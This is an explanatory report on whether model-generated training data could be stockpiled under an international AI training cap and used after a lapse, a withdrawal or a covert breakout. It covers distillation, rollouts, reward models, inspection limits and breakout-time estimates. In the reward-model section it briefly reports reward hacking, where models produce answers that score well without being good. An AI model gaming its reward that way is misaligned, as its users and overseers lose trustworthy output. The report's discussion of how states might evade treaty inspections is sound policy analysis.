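# Stockpiling model-generated training data for use after an AI agreement lapses or is broken

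## What is a stockpile of model-generated training data, and why might an agreement permit it?

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often centre on training, the stage at which a developer builds a model or makes it more capable. A cap on training would probably leave existing models running, because people and businesses already rely on them. These models would keep producing text, computer code and solutions to problems, which can be used to train other models. A state or company could save this output while the cap is in force and train on it after the cap expires, after leaving the agreement, or in secret. A data stockpile is model-generated data kept for training that the agreement prohibited when the data was generated.

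No such cap binds the United States or China today, so the question concerns the design of a future agreement. How much a stockpile would matter depends on what it adds to a later training run, how much time it saves and how quickly it becomes outdated.

### Basic terms

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is computation that changes the parameters. In its most common form, the model predicts each next piece of a passage, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference is running a finished model to produce output, such as a letter drafted by a chatbot, without changing its parameters.

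Models read and write in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The word "stockpiling" might be split into two or three. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion FLOP a second in a common 16-bit format. An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing capacity, whatever chips supply it.

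Developers call it distillation when one model, the student, trains on the output of another, the teacher. For example, a large model might work through 100,000 mathematics problems, and a smaller one might then train on the written solutions until it could produce similar ones. The student can also be as large as the teacher or larger, and the stored data can include more than prose. Much of the interest is in rollouts, which are recorded attempts at a task, often with a score that shows whether the attempt succeeded.

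Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to break or leave an agreement to its possession of the forbidden capability. The idea is familiar from the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. If a government decides on 1 January to abandon a training cap and has the forbidden model on 1 July, its breakout time is six months. A stockpile shortens that period only if the government would otherwise have spent part of it generating data.

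### What a training limit leaves free

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft has the United States and China lead a coalition and sets three thresholds for training. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter restatement from May 2026, keeps the same thresholds.

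| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft | Time to reach that size on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of a model that already exists | 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

The largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues give the first and last times in the table, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format. The middle time is scaled proportionally from theirs.

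Whether an agreement permits such a stockpile depends largely on how it defines training. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include initial training on large datasets, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts) and self-play. Running a model to answer questions does not optimise any parameters, so it falls outside the definition at any scale, as does saving the answers.

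As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter in use, and training on one token takes roughly six. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a model of 100 billion parameters could generate about five trillion tokens, and none of that compute would count towards a threshold. Training a new model of the same size on those tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the level at which training is banned. The party could therefore generate the data lawfully but would have to wait to train that model on it. It could test samples in the meantime, because a training run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, and that is enough to train a model of one billion parameters on some 1.7 trillion tokens.

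Scher and colleagues would rather limit a trained model's capabilities, but they use computation thresholds because nobody can predict capabilities with confidence before training. They observe that models trained with a given amount of computation grow more capable as algorithms and data improve. Under a fixed cap on operations, better data therefore remains one way to get a better model, and the strongest models available to generate it would be those that predate the agreement. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the computation that any new model could lawfully receive.

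The draft may not permit every stockpile, however. Article I commits parties not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and a government that openly amassed training data to use after the agreement ended would invite the charge that it was doing so. The draft also counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and it restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose systems. Work on a new technique for producing training data could fall under that restriction, but running an old model with familiar techniques and keeping the results probably would not. The articles that spell out the general duty in Article I cover training runs, chips and research, not stored text.

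### Why the drafters let existing models run

Scher and colleagues deliberately leave inference unrestricted. They want to stop the advance of dangerous capabilities while letting people keep the AI applications they already have, and they see the continued use of chips under inspection as an inducement for states to join. A ban on inference would be futile for many models anyway, because developers have published the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Scher and colleagues also consider shutting down chip production or destroying existing chips. This would lengthen breakout time, because a violator would first have to build up the capacity to make chips, which is slow and conspicuous. They decide against it because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they doubt that the longer breakout time is worth the loss.

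The drafters concede that inspectors can find out whether someone is creating a new AI much more easily than they can make sure that an existing one is not being used for dangerous inference, such as research towards superintelligence. They accepted this limitation because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for such work to make a substantial difference. More capable models have appeared since. The commentary warns that monitoring becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect. It also says that once a model can cause catastrophic harm through inference, or automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement must control inference as well as training.

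Data generation fits this scheme poorly. The drafters worry about inference with recognisably dangerous content. But a model that solves mathematics problems or repairs software to produce training data for a future student model does the same work it would do for a paying customer, and an inspector who read the output would find nothing alarming in it.

The proposed inspection methods do little to prevent stockpiling, because they are designed to prevent or detect training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so one proposal would link the chips with low-bandwidth cables that permit inference but prevent training. A data centre altered in this way can still generate text. Under another proposal, the operator declares what its chips are doing, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to verify the declaration. This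 can confirm that a computation was inference, but not what the operator did with the output afterwards.

### Stockpiles and ordinary logs

A company that runs an AI service accumulates model output without planning to. It may keep records of conversations and of the work of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) to bill customers, trace faults and detect abuse. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor inference to catch users who seek help with biological weapons. Investigating such a case would require some record of what the model wrote.

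Someone who builds a stockpile deliberately can design it around what the later student will need. The owner can choose tasks that are hard for present models, have the teacher attempt each one many times, test the answers, and store the attempts with their scores. Logs contain whatever users happened to ask. Much of that is repetitive, few answers come with a reliable check, and privacy law or customer contracts may restrict how long the company keeps the records and whether it may train on them. However, logs also provide real requests and signs of whether the user was satisfied, which a deliberate programme would struggle to imitate.

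A stockpile and an incidental archive would be hard to tell apart in law. The files may look alike and differ only in the owner's purpose for keeping them, which an inspector can rarely observe. A company could also keep ordinary logs and decide years later to filter and score them, turning an incidental archive into a stockpile without generating any new tokens. The inspection system might even add to the archive, because inspectors who rerun a declared piece of inference need the original input and some record of the original output for comparison. Somebody therefore has to keep the input and either the output or a digital fingerprint of it.

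### Lapse, withdrawal and covert breakout

Limits on training can stop binding in three ways, and a party's position differs a good deal from one to the next.

A lapse occurs when the agreement expires. Scher and colleagues gave their draft unlimited duration, so a lapse would arise under some other agreement, such as a five-year pause. The party then has all the chips it operated under inspection, any it lawfully added, and all its old models. It has also had the whole term to collect data, and it knew the end date from the start. It would have enough computing power to pass the old training limit quickly. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, although a frontier model would need far more computation. Every other party is released from the agreement on the same day. If they have all stored data,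 a stockpile gives an advantage only if it is bigger or better than the others.

A party that withdraws leaves openly, at a time it chooses. What it keeps depends on the terms of exit, which in this draft include twelve months' notice and the removal or disabling of large chip clusters. A state that honoured those terms would keep its models and data, which fit on ordinary storage devices, but would have almost no hardware to train on. If it defied them, it would keep its chips but risk sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack on its data centres. The drafters acknowledge that such threats do not always work, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions. The time available to a withdrawing party is whatever it has used before announcing its withdrawal, plus the notice period if it observes one. After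 the announcement, the other parties know that they have a reason to act.

In a covert breakout, a party stays in the agreement and trains in secret. It still has its old models and can download any that others have published. Getting chips is harder, because it must either hide some from the inspectors or misuse declared ones under their supervision. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They call the outcome unclear at 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100 would take nearly four months. The party can train only until it is detected, and it cannot know in advance how long that will be. Computing power is scarcer here than in a lapse or an open withdrawal with the chips intact,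 so the party has a stronger reason to prepare its data beforehand. It can generate the data lawfully on declared chips and then use the hidden ones only for training.

### The state of US-China talks

An agreement like the MIRI draft would need the United States and China at its centre, and their talks on AI are recent. According to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing in September 2026, reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations. At a summit in Washington the same month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI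 agreement. The channel places no limit on training. In MIRI's sketch of a path to a treaty, communication channels between officials belong to the second stage, and negotiations over verifiable limits on training come later.

The summit also produced a plan for further talks, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that it would cover methods for testing models and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the talks had not started. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public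 statements had not settled who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump also promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. It remains unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place and, if so, what it produced. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes and expects the two presidents to meet next at the Group of 20 summit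 in Miami in December.

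## What can stored model output contribute to a later training run?

Developers train a language model in stages, and they can use stored output in any of them. Pre-training comes first and uses the most data, often trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples of what the developer wants, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning trains the model on attempts that a program or another model has scored.

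| What the party stores | Where it enters training | What the later run must still generate |
|---|---|---|
| Web text that a model has rewritten | Pre-training | Nothing |
| Worked solutions and rollouts | Fine-tuning | Nothing |
| Tasks with automatic checks | Reinforcement learning | The new model's attempts |
| Scores and preferences | Training a reward model, which then grades attempts in reinforcement learning | The new model's attempts |

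Most of the public evidence comes from models far smaller than those an agreement would restrict, because the developers of the largest models disclose little about their data. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the paper on DeepSeek's V4 model is more than 50 pages long but has only two paragraphs on training data.

### Rewritten text for pre-training

A developer can make this kind of data by asking a model to rewrite a web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, and the model presents them more clearly. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study led from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They mixed web text with rewritten text in different proportions and measured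 validation loss, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. With the larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook chapters, and models trained only on those chapters did clearly worse than models trained on web text. The owner of such a stockpile would therefore also need a large body of human writing, which any developer of large models already has.

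The best proportion of rewritten text is uncertain. Kang and colleagues found it to be about 30%. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face trained students of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. A strong collection of filtered web text gave 13.8 points. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems raised this to 15.3, and rewriting them as tables raised it to 14.8. When they varied the proportion, rewritten text helped at every level between 10% and 90%, and most between 60% and 80%. The two groups used different source pages, instructions and measures, which could explain the gap, but the owner of a stockpile would have to find the best proportion by experiment. Runs as small as Hugging Face's would need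 no approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

But results from small models may not hold for large ones. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their trends to larger student models, high proportions of rewritten text looked less useful. Their largest student had three billion parameters, and a frontier model has hundreds of times as many.

Developers of much larger models nevertheless use the method. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model of about one trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a test on an early version of the model. That version correctly answered 23.8% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark after ten passes over the same encyclopedia text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewordings. Moonshot then applied the method to other collections but reworded each at most twice. The report lists factual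 errors and scaling to very large datasets as open problems.

A few developers also publish quantities. For the 400-billion-parameter model in Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues' *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, one trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were computer code. The full collection held 20 trillion tokens, so model-generated text made up around 40% of it if all of DatologyAI's output was included. Other recent reports describe similar data. *Motif 3* (2026) lists synthetic question-answer pairs in a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, the largest part of which is ordinary web documents. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generated code reviews, rewrites and translations between programming languages, and finds that they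 complement code written by people.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French developer Pleias and several universities, goes further and replaces web text entirely with SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models trained on natural text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open questions. It did poorly on tests that rewarded broad knowledge of the web. Niklaus and colleagues had earlier tested the 2025 release of SYNTH, which scored 10.0 points against 13.8 for filtered web text. They trained for less time, compared SYNTH with a stronger web collection, and included several benchmarks of everyday common sense, which models learn poorly from generated text. Wholly synthetic pre-training can evidently produce a working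 small model, but it is a weak basis for a general one.

The teacher model does not need to be very capable to produce this kind of data. In the Hugging Face experiments, a generator with one billion parameters worked as well as one with 27 billion, even when the student had 6.2 billion. Kang and colleagues saw an improvement from a three-billion to an eight-billion generator, but none from eight billion to 70 billion. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the data, and warned that careless generation can bring no benefit or even do harm. Anyone can download models of that size, so a party that stored rewritten text would have little that its rivals could not make themselves.

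### Worked solutions for fine-tuning

Solutions to hard problems depend more on the teacher's ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons at length before answering, and several smaller models distilled from it. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on the Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 selected samples. DeepSeek reported that its students, which learned from a file of the stronger model's solutions, did better than small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning.

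Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes model-generated training data good. In each, they varied one step of the procedure, produced 31,600 questions with answers, and fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on the result. They then used the best version of each step to produce 1.2 million worked solutions, 850,000 in mathematics and the rest in code and science. Fine-tuning on this set raised the model's average on 12 benchmarks from 24.0 to 55.3. DeepSeek's own student model of that size averaged 42.9 after training on 800,000 samples.

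Much of the difference came from the choice of questions. Guha and colleagues got their best results by drawing questions from one or two good sources and favoring difficult ones. They could also enlarge a set at least sixteenfold by collecting several answers to each question. The stockpile's owner can select questions and collect answers during the agreement, although finding a good selection takes some small-scale fine-tuning.

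Rollouts by AI agents, which record the commands an agent gave to a computer and what came back, work in a similar way. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of them. Its average on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8, and its success rate in repairing faults in real software rose from 29% to 54%. When they enlarged the dataset by recording more attempts at the same tasks, the gains stopped somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 rollouts. Performance continued to improve when they had a model rewrite one group of tasks in many new forms. Leaving an old model to work through a fixed list of tasks for years would thus produce much more data without a corresponding improvement in the model trained on it. The strongest available model also produced the least useful training data in these experiments, which complicates any plan to rely on the best model of the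 day.

### Tasks with automatic checks

The smallest useful store may contain only tasks and a means of checking solutions to them, such as mathematics problems with their answers or programming exercises with tests that the code must pass. The owner can use these for reinforcement learning, in which the new model attempts the tasks itself.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned to reason in this way without worked examples. At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and a simple program checked the final answers and their format. Over 10,400 steps, its first-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Those figures imply about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 different questions. So the reusable part of the run was a modest list of problems with answers, and the model generated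 everything else as it trained.

People wrote many of the questions in use today, but models can produce tasks too. Moonshot's Kimi K2 report describes a system that generates software tools and tasks that require them, then checks whether an agent has completed the tasks. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on rollouts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming puzzles with automatically generated tests. Its average score on three agent benchmarks was 15.1 before the reinforcement learning and 21.7 after it.

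That was their best set of tasks out of eight. Only one other set raised the score by more than two points, and repeated runs differ by about that much by chance. The quality of a set of tasks is hard to judge by inspection, so an owner who had never trained on the store might later find most of it worthless. The order of the stages also mattered. The same method raised the average only from 2.7 to 3.6 when applied to the original model, without fine-tuning on rollouts first.

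The two kinds of data are more useful together. After training on 10,000 rollouts and then 5,000 checked tasks, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 27.9 across all seven benchmarks, slightly better than the 27.4 it reached with 100,000 rollouts alone.

### Scores and preferences for reward models

A program cannot check whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers train a reward model to predict how highly a judge would rate an answer. Its training data consist of answers with scores, or pairs of answers labeled to show which is better.

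DeepSeek used its earlier V3 model to compare pairs of answers to the same request. It asked the model four times which answer was better, shuffling the order so that position would not influence the result. It then averaged the four scores and kept only the pairs in which one answer scored clearly higher. This yielded 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek also collected 106,000 requests with model-written answers labelled safe or unsafe. A party with a capable model could accumulate millions of such judgements.

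A reward model trained on stored preferences only approximates good judgement, and a model trained against it for long enough starts to produce answers that score well without being good, which developers call reward hacking. DeepSeek had seen this happen in longer runs, so in the last stage of R1's training it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. For mathematics and code it avoided learned reward models. Stored preferences can therefore improve a new model's style, but they are poorly suited to improving its answers beyond what the original judge could recognise as good.

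### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A stockpile can do more than help its owner catch up with older models, because the owner can select which outputs to train on. The older model (the teacher) makes many attempts at each task, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the new model (the student) trains on those. The student learns to do on its first attempt what the teacher managed only occasionally. If it trained on everything the teacher wrote, it would copy the mistakes too.

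Suppose a teacher model solves tasks of a certain type 20% of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the teacher solves about 89% of the tasks at least once. On 100 tasks, about 200 of its 1,000 attempts succeed. The checker discards the other 800, and the student model receives correct solutions to about 89 tasks. If the student learned perfectly from these solutions, it would solve about 89% of similar tasks on the first try. Real students learn less than that, and the calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If the teacher always solves the same 20 tasks and never the other 80, further attempts solve no new tasks.

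A model can improve substantially by training on its own attempts when a program checks them. R1-Zero was trained this way, with no outside teacher, and its success rate rose fivefold to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from a group of attempts raised accuracy further, to 86.7%.

R1-Zero repeated the cycle thousands of times, however, and each round began with a slightly better model that could solve problems its predecessor could not. A party under a training cap cannot do this at scale, so its store holds the results of a single round by a fixed teacher. More attempts can partly compensate, since a teacher with a 1% chance of solving each task per try will solve about 63% of tasks at least once in 100 tries, but tasks the teacher never solves will remain unsolved until training resumes.

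Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters to remove bad ones, and trained a student model on the 31,600 that remained. In mathematics, no filter beat a random choice of half the answers, and in every subject a student trained on the whole unfiltered set did about as well as any other. But the student was much weaker than its teachers and could presumably learn useful methods even from solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Filtering should matter more when the student starts near the teacher's level and the teacher usually fails the tasks. That is the case of interest here, and these experiments did not test it.

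The method depends on the checker, and more so as tasks get harder. In the example above, a checker that accepts a tenth of wrong answers would pass 80 wrong solutions along with the 200 right ones, so 29% of the student's training data would be wrong. If the teacher succeeded only 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts would give ten correct solutions and the same checker would pass 99 wrong ones, so 91% of the stored solutions would be wrong. Choosing the teacher's most common answer instead of using a checker works only if the teacher gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

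Mathematics, programming, and some games and simulations have reliable checks. The only quick way to judge a business strategy, legal argument or research proposal is to use another model, which has the weakness that DeepSeek found. The owner of a stockpile could therefore expect a student model to exceed its teachers in mathematics and code, but should expect much less in other subjects. Mathematics and code matter a lot to a training agreement because much AI research consists of writing and testing code.

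A student model can also surpass the model that prepared its data if the knowledge in that data comes from another source. When a model rewrites web pages, the information comes from the original pages, so gaps in the rewriting model's knowledge do little to limit the student.

### The model-collapse objection

A well-known argument against training on model output is that it leads to model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. In this process, a model trains on human text and generates a new collection, a second model trains only on that collection and generates another, and so on. Each model produces rare words and unusual ideas slightly less often than they appear in its training data, so the next model sees fewer still. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises the result as a fall in performance with each cycle until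 the model is useless. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves the effect for a simple case in which each generation estimates a bell curve from samples produced by the previous one. Each estimate of the curve's spread contains errors, and the next generation builds on them.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if only 0.1% of the data is synthetic. If that held for large language models, a stockpile would be a liability. But Kang and colleagues note that the theory concerns much simpler statistical models and that the accompanying experiment used a model with 124 million parameters, trained on children's stories.

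Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the main reply in 2024, which is that developers add generated text to their human text rather than replacing it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) explains that a model's error can then stay within a fixed bound instead of growing with each generation. *The Deterministic Horizon* reaches a compatible conclusion, since even 1% real data changes its result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, an August 2026 survey, treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and avoidable when they keep a large enough share of real data.

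Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* relays the criticism that researchers have used the term for several different kinds of failure. By the broadest definitions, any student model that does worse than it would have if trained on natural text has "collapsed", even if it is still a good model.

A party that trains on a stockpile is in a much milder situation than the one Shumailov and colleagues described, because it goes through only one generation and still has its human text. Kang and colleagues studied this case and found that rewritten text caused no deterioration at any scale they could foresee, while textbook chapters composed by a model produced losses like those the collapse literature predicts. Niklaus and colleagues saw benefits with as much as 90% rewritten text, so the proportion of model-generated text also matters less than the strong version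 of the collapse theory suggests.

Another danger is that the stored output is monotonous. Niklaus and colleagues had several small models write 10,000 mathematical word problems each, and more than 7,600 of those by Alibaba's Qwen 3 began in exactly the same way. The output of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 was sloppier, with complete solutions in only 68% of a smaller sample, but it was more varied and made better training data than Qwen's. *Learning from Synthetic Data* reports a related problem in an eight-billion-parameter model that trained on accumulated synthetic examples. Its strong skills improved while its weak ones deteriorated, which an average score can conceal. A party that had generated its whole store with one model and a few fixed instructions might discover such a flaw only after it had begun training in earnest, when making a replacement would take up the time that the store was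 meant to save.

### What a store cannot supply

Stored data cannot correct mistakes that only the new model makes. In R1-Zero's training, the model learned from the differences among its own 16 answers to a question. The algorithm took each answer's score, subtracted the group's average and divided by the spread of the scores. If all 16 answers were right, or all 16 were wrong, there was no difference to learn from. Questions were therefore useful only if the model solved them some of the time, and the set of useful questions changed as the model improved. A list of tasks chosen to challenge the models of 2026 might be too easy for a much stronger successor.

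Old rollouts have a similar limitation, because they show an old model's mistakes. The eight-billion-parameter agent trained by Raoof and colleagues tended to keep thinking and searching through files without getting to the repair. Reinforcement learning replaced this habit with a shorter routine of exploring, changing the code and submitting it. The training could correct the habit because it scored the agent's own behaviour. Recordings of a different model would have corrected it less directly, since that model may have had other bad habits. The party must therefore generate fresh attempts once it starts training, however much data it has saved.

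The store also contains no information about events after its owner closed it. SYNTH had this problem on a small scale. Its Wikipedia articles came from a fixed snapshot, so its developers added documents on recent events and on AI research published since. A party under a training cap could do the same, because it would remain free to collect new human writing. But it could not collect users' reactions to a model that did not yet exist. Users find faults that no one thought to test for, and they could report a new model's faults only after its release.

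## How much could a stockpile shorten breakout time?

To build the forbidden model, a party that decides to break or leave a training agreement must assemble enough chips, settle the design through research and trial runs, generate the training data, carry out the main training run, and then refine and test the result (post-training). A stockpile removes only the data generation step, so it can save at most the time that step would have taken. How much that saving matters depends on how long the other steps take.

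### The other stages

Assembling chips can take anywhere from no time to many years. After a lapse, or an open withdrawal in which the party keeps its hardware, the chips are already running. For a party that has to build, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives two benchmarks. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more if existing chips and the industry that makes them had been dismantled under the agreement.

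The time for research and trial runs is harder to estimate, partly because a party can do some of this work while the agreement is in force. Finke warns that developers who are confident an agreement will not be renewed could prepare for larger efforts before it expires, and that the limits might need to be amended to cover this. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better training methods but does not restrict small training runs. This stage might take anywhere from a few weeks to many months, depending on how well the party has prepared.

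The calculations below assume that research, post-training, testing and assembling chips take 180 days in total. This is a round number chosen for illustration, and a different one would change the results considerably. If assembling the chips took four months, about 60 days would remain for the rest.

### A worked example

The compute needed to generate data depends on how many active parameters the teacher model has, and the compute needed to train on that data depends on how many the student has. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use a small fraction of their parameters at a time. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, which *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) calls the standard estimate, and training one takes about six.

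Let T be the number of active parameters in the teacher, S the number in the student, and D the number of tokens in the finished dataset. Let k be the number of samples the teacher writes for each one that the party keeps. Then, ignoring the instructions that the teacher reads:

- Generation takes about 2 × k × T × D FLOP.
- Training takes about 6 × S × D FLOP.

Suppose the teacher and student each have 100 billion active parameters, and the party keeps all 10 trillion tokens the teacher generates as training data. Generating the data then takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on it takes 6 × 10²⁴, six times the level at which the draft bans training. A dataset of this size is realistic, since DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large.

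The party has 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second. Jobs run below this peak, and the fraction they reach is called utilisation. At 10% utilisation, generation takes 23.4 days. At 40%, training takes 17.5 days. Generation takes longer, even though it needs only a third as much computation, because its utilisation is lower. A party with a finished stockpile would save 57% of its chip time on these two stages. But when the other 180 days are included, breakout time falls only from 221 days to 198, about 11%.

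The 57% does not depend on the number of chips or the size of the dataset, because both stages grow or shrink with them. The ratio of generation time to training time is:

(k ÷ 3) × (T ÷ S) × (training utilisation ÷ generation utilisation)

In the example this is 1/3 × 1 × 4, or 4/3. A party that breaks out of an agreement presumably wants a better model than its old ones, and may make it bigger. Under the formula, generation's share of chip time falls from 57% to 31% if the student is three times the size of the teacher, and to 12% if it is ten times the size.

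The SYNTH dataset project offers a rough check on the example. *It's All Training* reports that the developers spent 10,804 H100-hours on generation and 4,936 on training, so generation took 69% of the total. Niklaus and colleagues list only about 4,000 hours for generating SYNTH, which would reduce the share to 45%. SYNTH's teachers had up to 12 billion parameters and its main student had 0.6 billion, which raises generation's share relative to the example, but the student went through the data about twice, which lowers it.

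### Measured speeds

Generating text uses chips inefficiently because a model writes one token at a time. Engineers at Hugging Face explain that when a model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. When the model writes, the chip must fetch the parameters and a record of the text so far from memory at each step. Each step adds only one token to each text, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Operators reduce this waste by having the model write as many texts at once as fit in memory.

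We can compare the assumed 10% with several published measurements. Hugging Face ran 18 models on H100s, tuned each one's settings for the highest output, and had them rewrite web pages as tutorials. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s in which some machines read prompts and others write answers, so its writing speed is an upper bound for the whole system. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives the highest speed across many configurations of a similar model. Niklaus and colleagues list the chip time for REWIRE, a 400-billion-token dataset rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model.

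The table converts each speed to a utilisation, using two FLOP per active parameter. The last two columns apply that utilisation to the example of a 100-billion-parameter teacher on 10,000 chips.

| Model and active parameters | Source | Tokens per second per H100 | Utilisation | Generation stage | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Niklaus and colleagues | 316 | 4.5% | 52 days | 75% |
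| gpt-oss-120b, 5 billion | Hugging Face | 6,117 | 6.2% | 38 days | 68% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Hugging Face | 1,724 | 9.4% | 25 days | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1, 37 billion | SemiAnalysis | 1,376 | 10% | 23 days | 56% |
| DeepSeek, 37 billion | SGLang Team | 2,788 | 21% | 11 days | 39% |

A stockpile would shorten the whole breakout time by 5% to 21%, depending on the measurement, and 10% is a reasonable middle figure. The result is less sensitive to training utilisation. Generation would take half of the chip time if utilisation were 30% instead of 40%, and 62.5% if it were 50%.

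Part of the range comes from differences in skill at running models. Hugging Face nearly doubled the speed of gpt-oss-120b, from 3,138 to 6,117 tokens a second per chip, by spreading the model over two chips instead of one, which freed memory for processing more texts at once. A party that had run models lawfully for years would probably have learned to run them efficiently. It could then generate new data quickly after a breakout, so a stockpile would save it less time.

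Chips produce fewer tokens in total when each user must receive them quickly. When SemiAnalysis required that each user receive 50 tokens a second, the H100s produced only 74 tokens a second per chip, about a nineteenth of the peak measurement. A commercial chatbot service therefore accumulates logs much more slowly than the same chips could generate data for a stockpile, although the logs cost nothing extra.

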